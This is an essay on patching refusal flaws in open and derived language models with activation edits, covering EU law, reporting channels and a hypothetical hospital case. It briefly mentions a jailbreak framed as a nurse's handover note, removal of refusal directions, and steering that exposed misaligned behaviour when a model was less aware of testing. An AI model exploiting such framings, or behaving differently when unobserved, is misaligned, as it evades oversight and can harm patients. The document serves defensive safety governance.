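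Embedding a patch changes the model's weights, so the source model's signature no longer matches and whoever embeds the patch has to sign the new weights. A signature on a faulty patch remains valid after the provider withdraws the patch, so recipients need a current list of withdrawn patches.

Users of a hosted service can't tell from a signed patch file whether the patch is running. Sharif has proposed an internet standard under which a service would tie a signing key to a particular deployed model and sign each of the model's answers. The proposal is an individual draft, and a dishonest deployer who controlled the key could presumably still sign answers from an unpatched model.

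## Who should apply the patch: provider, modifier or deployer

None of the three parties is fully equipped to apply a patch. The table compares what each can see and do.

| | Provider | Modifier | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the fault | Can trace it in the source model | Knows what later training changed | Sees failures in real use |
| Weights and activations | Its own models, hosted fine-tunes and public derivatives | Its own derivative | Only if it runs the weights itself |
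| Knowledge of the use | Little | The field, such as medicine | The actual users and tasks |
| Testing | Strong on safety, weak on the field | Has benchmarks for the field | Can test its own prompts and workflow |
| Reach | Every user of a hosted model | People who return for a new version | Its own users |
| Main cost | Deriving the patch and fitting it to derivatives | Refitting, testing and republishing | Testing before use |

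### How access changes the answer

With a hosted model, only the provider can apply an activation edit. One change on the server reaches every user, and the provider can reverse it as quickly as it was made. A company that builds on the model through an API can compare answers before and after the change, but it can't inspect or adjust the edit.

When a provider hosts a customer's fine-tuned model, the provider holds the weights and can fit a patch to the model, but the customer has the test questions, which may be confidential. The provider could offer both the patched and unpatched versions for two weeks so that the customer can run its tests through the API before the switch.

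Once people have downloaded the weights, the provider can only publish a patch and try to persuade them to use it.

### The provider patches centrally

When the provider applies the patch, nobody downstream needs any skill, and users who would never read a security notice are still protected. Large laboratories already have the expertise. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 during its pre-release safety assessment to see how it behaved when it was less aware of being tested. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, subtracting a vector for this awareness raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to 8%.

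That was an evaluation, and Anthropic did not present the steering as part of the product. In May 2024, it did serve an edited model to the public as a demonstration. For a day, visitors to its website could talk to "Golden Gate Claude", which brought the Golden Gate Bridge into almost every conversation. These examples don't establish whether any laboratory uses an activation edit as a permanent fix in a commercial service, and a company could do so without announcing it.

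The main objection to a central patch is that it can silently change behaviour that customers rely on. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A scores each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses the score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A routine update makes System A more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what its scores mean. The other vendors tested their systems with the old scores, so System C may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

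A refusal patch could also break programs that rely on the model's output. If a language model summarises notes for another program and a patch makes it refuse notes about overdoses, the program might receive an apology where it expects a list of drugs. Providers can reduce this risk by announcing patches in advance, giving each patched version its own name, and keeping the old version available for a short time, which may have to be only days if the flaw is serious.

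Central patching also takes a lot of work if the provider tries to cover public derivatives. If a specialist needs three days to fit and test a patch for one model, patching all 1,966 direct fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B would take about 27 person-years. But if downloads are as concentrated among these fine-tunes as they are on Hugging Face as a whole, the top 1.5%, or about 30 models, account for nearly all the downloads. Patching only those would take about 90 working days.

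### The modifier patches and retests

The modifier has the derivative's training data and benchmarks, and controls the page where people download it. It also knows when it will next train the model, so it can embed the patch after the last round, when no further training will weaken it. If the modifier's training weakened the model's refusals, it is also arguably fair that the modifier should repair them. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that modifiers can create risks by compromising a model's safety features, which can make rules aimed only at the original developers ineffective.

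Many modifiers have little reason to apply a patch. A hobbyist who uploaded a medical model last year earns nothing from it and may have stopped reading messages about it. A company that sells the model to hospitals has more reason to apply it, because it has paying customers, support staff and a reputation to protect. It makes sense to expect patches from commercial modifiers and to plan for most of the others doing nothing.

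### The deployer decides for its own use

The same false refusal does more harm in some deployments than in others. A model that won't discuss lethal doses is tolerable in a school but not in a poisons unit. Only the deployer knows which questions its users ask, so it has a good claim to choose the strength of the patch or to reject it.

The obvious problem is that tuning a patch takes skill. Ramp, a financial technology company, built a tool called Steer that lets people try activation steering on a language model. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) reports that Ramp's engineers first struggled with the instability of Qwen2.5-7B, then moved to a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested 1,280 configurations to choose the layers and strengths. A single refusal patch should need far fewer trials, because Steer had to work for many different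 concepts, but a hospital's IT department still could not be expected to tune one unaided.

Deployers may also choose badly because other people bear the harm. A deployer whose app competes on how rarely it refuses might switch the patch off, and people harmed by the app's users would have no say. So a deployer's right to adjust a patch is easier to defend when the main risk is to its own work than to strangers.

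### The provider publishes and others apply

This arrangement gives each party the work it does best. The provider derives the edit and publishes it with its settings and tests, the modifier fits it to the derivative, and the deployer tests the result in its own deployment. It is the best of the four arrangements for downloaded weights, but only if the provider publishes the settings and tests along with the vector. The layer and strength usually need tuning on each derivative, and most recipients couldn't do that with the vector alone.

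A provider could itself fit the patch to the 30 most-used derivatives and publish a tool that automates the search for everyone else. Companies that host many open models could run the tool for their customers. This would still miss abandoned models on private servers.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates models and the systems built from them separately. Its "provider" is whoever places a model or system on the market under their own name, so a modifier or deployer can become a provider. From here on, "original provider" means the organisation that released the original model.

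Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission (2025) explains in its July guidelines that free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model could pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must also assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

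The guidelines estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6·P·D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Qwen3-8B has 8.2 billion parameters, and Qwen reports training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a sixth of the systemic-risk threshold. Unless the Commission designates the model separately, these rules plausibly don't oblige its original provider to repair a refusal flaw, let alone to send the repair to makers of derivatives. Models released before August 2025, as this one was, also have until August 2027 to comply with the duties that do apply.

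A provider's duty to reduce risks from a model with systemic risk plausibly includes fixing serious flaws in its own versions of the model. The guidelines treat the provider's later changes as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a provider can embed a patch without creating a new model with new duties. Under the guidelines, different considerations apply when somebody else modifies the model, and there is no express duty to patch that person's copy.

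The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require fixes, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A recall would not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

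The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Its Commitment 8 covers responsibility within the provider's own company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must assign four roles: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The provider must also give the people in those roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A provider could use this structure to name an owner for each patch, but it doesn't specify who should act when the fault is in another organisation's derivative.

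Signing the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that the provider complies. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only harmonised technical standards can do that, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

### Whether a patch turns its user into a provider

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of this is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

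The guidelines don't mention activation edits, so applying the test to one is an inference, but an edit to Qwen3-8B's refusal behavior would fall far below the threshold. A third of the model's training compute is about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Deriving a refusal direction from 400 prompts of 50 tokens takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁴, and writing it into the weights takes about 10¹⁰ more.

| Change to Qwen3-8B | Operations | Share of the one-third threshold |
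|---|---|---|
| Derive and embed a refusal direction | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | About one two-billionth |
| Fine-tune all weights on 100 million tokens | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ | About one 120,000th |
| Fine-tune all weights on 12 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²³ | All of it |

The patch's share is even smaller than these figures, because for a model without systemic risk the Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters. A runtime edit doesn't update any parameters, and testing doesn't count either. A small safety patch would therefore almost certainly not make a modifier or deployer the provider of a new general-purpose model.

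However, compute is a poor measure of this kind of change. Removing the refusal direction takes no more computation than strengthening it, yet removing it from a model with systemic risk could change that risk significantly with negligible compute. Because the compute test is only an indicator, whoever removed the direction could arguably become the modified model's provider. Measuring behaviour directly would make more sense, but Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, in a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, found it hard to set thresholds for how much a model's behaviour must change before it counts as a new model.

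With hosted fine-tuning, the first question is who made the modification. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor. This suggests that if the original provider applies a patch to a customer's hosted model, the patch would usually count as the original provider's change, even if the customer asked for it.

### Patches inside high-risk systems

A deployer has to consider a second test if the Act classes its use of AI as high-risk, as it does for recruitment and many medical devices. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider. A modification is substantial if the original safety assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

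A patch that a hospital adds on its own initiative could meet this definition. CERRE lists fine-tuning, unlearning, replacing guardrails and changing safety thresholds among the changes that may alter a system's risk. But EU product guidance treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. A patch that restores the refusals described in the system's documentation looks like maintenance, but the classification is much less certain for one that makes the system refuse more clinical questions, because that may affect its accuracy. The Commission was still working on guidelines for substantial modification when CERRE published its analysis in June 2026.

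Vendors can avoid much of this uncertainty by planning for patches in the first assessment. They could specify the permitted kinds of edit, a maximum strength, the tests that every patch must pass and the conditions for withdrawing it. A patch within those limits would be a foreseen change. A hospital can't add such a plan to the vendor's assessment afterwards, so it has a strong practical reason to get the patch from the vendor.

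Article 25 also requires a system's original provider to tell whoever takes over responsibility for a modified version about known limitations and failure modes, and to give them technical access for testing. This does not apply if the provider has clearly said that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models to high-risk systems must agree in writing what information and help they will give. This rule exempts open-source tools but not open general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a written agreement would work for a model that thousands of companies download without contacting its maker.

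None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the rules now start in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that medical devices will have to meet these rules alongside existing device law.

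Deployers of high-risk systems will then have to follow the instructions for use, arrange human oversight, monitor the system and, if they find a serious risk, report it and suspend use. Their current duties under the Act are much lighter. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes the transparency rules that began to apply in August 2026, which require deployers to disclose deepfakes, for example. None of these rules requires a deployer to install a patch.

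### Liability, licences and US rules

Under Article 16 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, a person who changes a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital whose model is part of a medical device should therefore find out who is allowed to patch it without waiting until 2028.

Civil liability will also change under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by the lack of a safety update that was within its control, and someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable in its place. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It should therefore give a company that sells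 a medical model a reason to patch it, without changing a hobbyist's incentives.

Licences mostly permit patching without requiring it. Qwen3-8B comes with the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone change and redistribute the model, without warranty, as long as they mark the files they have changed. The CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, used for the image generator Stable Diffusion, goes further and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. A provider could copy that clause and make a patched release the latest version, but it would struggle to enforce the clause against thousands of modifiers.

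A provider that required users to install updates might also lose its open-source exemption under the AI Act. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, but a duty to install updates is not clearly such a term. Selling help is safer, because the guidelines allow a provider to offer paid support, update systems and plug-ins for an open model without losing the exemption, as long as the model remains free to use without them. A provider could publish each patch for free and charge companies for fitting it, which would give the provider a reason to keep producing patches.

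The closest US rules are narrower. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 50 times as many as were used to train Qwen3-8B. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a manufacturer's predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make the changes described in the plan without a new application each time. Such a plan could cover activation edits in the same way as CERRE's foreseen changes, although the agency did not write its guidance with them in mind.

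### Reporting the flaw

Before anyone can make a patch, the original provider has to hear about the fault. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of reporting flaws in AI systems in *FLARE-AI* and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The next table shows the routes most relevant to a flaw in an open model and the route the researchers built.

| Route | Systems covered | Reports accepted | Required fields | Coordinates with other organisations |
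|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI forms | The company's own | Vulnerabilities; one OpenAI form takes safety incidents | 4–9 | Yes, except that OpenAI form |
| CERT/CC, a US centre for software flaws | Any | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | Security incidents | 18–20 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | Incidents | 15 | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Any | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | No |
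| AI Incident Database | Any | Incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards | 7 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any | All of these | 6 | Yes, if the reporter chooses |

Eight of the 12 existing reporting routes coordinate with other organisations in some way, but Longpre and colleagues found that recipients don't share reports by default. Someone who finds a flaw affecting several companies therefore has to notify each one. Only three of the routes accept anonymous reports, and many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know the routes existed.

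FLARE-AI is a single form that produces a standard, machine-readable report and sends it to every recipient the reporter selects. Longpre and colleagues developed it with CERT, MITRE, Hugging Face and several model developers. It could help with inherited flaws because one report could go to both the original provider and the makers of the main derivatives. Most existing forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the details to a free-text box. For a derivative, the recipient also needs the exact version, the compression and the chat template. Otherwise, the recipient may test a model that doesn't have the fault.

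Patches need a route from the original provider to the people running derivatives. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that send reports to anyone subscribed to a tag such as "Llama 3.3". The centres could use the same tags to send advisories about fixes. For example, a hospital's vendor could subscribe to "Qwen3-8B" and receive a notice with the affected versions, a harmless way to check for the fault, the patch, and a list of the derivatives on which somebody has tested it. Hugging Face could also display the notice on every model page that lists Qwen3-8B as the parent.

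Official EU channels handle incident reports and complaints, but they don't distribute fixes. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers of models with systemic risk send serious-incident reports to the AI Office through a secure platform. These reports concern events such as deaths or serious harm to health, so a refusal flaw found in testing would not normally qualify. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can also complain to the AI Office if its provider breaks the rules.

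### A refusal flaw in a hospital's model

Suppose a researcher finds that Qwen3-8B will explain how to poison someone if the request looks like a nurse's handover note. A company sells a medical fine-tune of the model, and a hospital runs a 4-bit copy on its own servers with llama.cpp. Staff use it to summarise notes and look up drug information. All details and figures here are invented.

The researcher reports the flaw to Qwen and CERT/CC without publishing the prompts. Qwen reproduces it, derives a refusal direction from the chat model and finds a setting that works on that model. It then tries the direction on its 30 most-used derivatives, including the medical model, which has the same flaw. Qwen privately sends the company the direction, its settings and the harmful test prompts, and agrees on a publication date with it.

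The company fits the edit because it has the full-precision weights and the medical benchmarks. It finds that the edit works best one layer earlier than in the source model. Because the hospital uses llama.cpp, the company embeds a selective edit like SPECTRA's in the weights instead of sending a vector. It keeps an unpatched copy for future training, compresses the patched model and tests it again, finding that the attack success rate has fallen from 40% to 10%. It releases the model under a new version number, with a notice that staff may see more refusals.

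The hospital now runs its own test on 1,000 harmless questions from its records, with the patient details removed.

| Harmless questions | Number | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| About overdoses and poisoning | 100 | 2 | 17 |
| All others | 900 | 18 | 22 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 39 |

The overall refusal rate has risen by 1.9 points. If the patch caused 21 new refusals and removed 2 old ones, the upper 95% confidence limit on the increase is about 2.7 points, so the model passes a test that allows an increase of up to 3 points. But the model now refuses one in six of the emergency department's questions about overdoses. Neither Qwen nor the company would have noticed this without knowing what the hospital's staff ask.

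The hospital installs the patched model for general use. It keeps the old version for the emergency department's poisons team, with a separate login and a log of every request. It sends the failed questions to the company, which lowers the patch's strength slightly and adds overdose questions to its tests for the next version. The hospital also checks that the program that reads the model's summaries flags a refusal for a member of staff instead of recording that the patient takes no drugs.

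If the model is part of a medical device, leaving this work to the company also matters legally. The company can assess the patch under its existing approval, while a hospital that edited the weights itself might take on the manufacturer's duties. Keeping two versions in use would also need the company's agreement.

The plan is harder to follow if a volunteer made the medical model and has since disappeared. The hospital could pay a specialist to fit the patch, or move to a maintained model. In the meantime, it could restrict access and add a filter to catch requests that resemble the published description of the flaw. Switching on the plain vector in llama.cpp would be quick, but the model would then refuse many of the hospital's legitimate questions, which often resemble harmful ones, so the filter is the better temporary measure.
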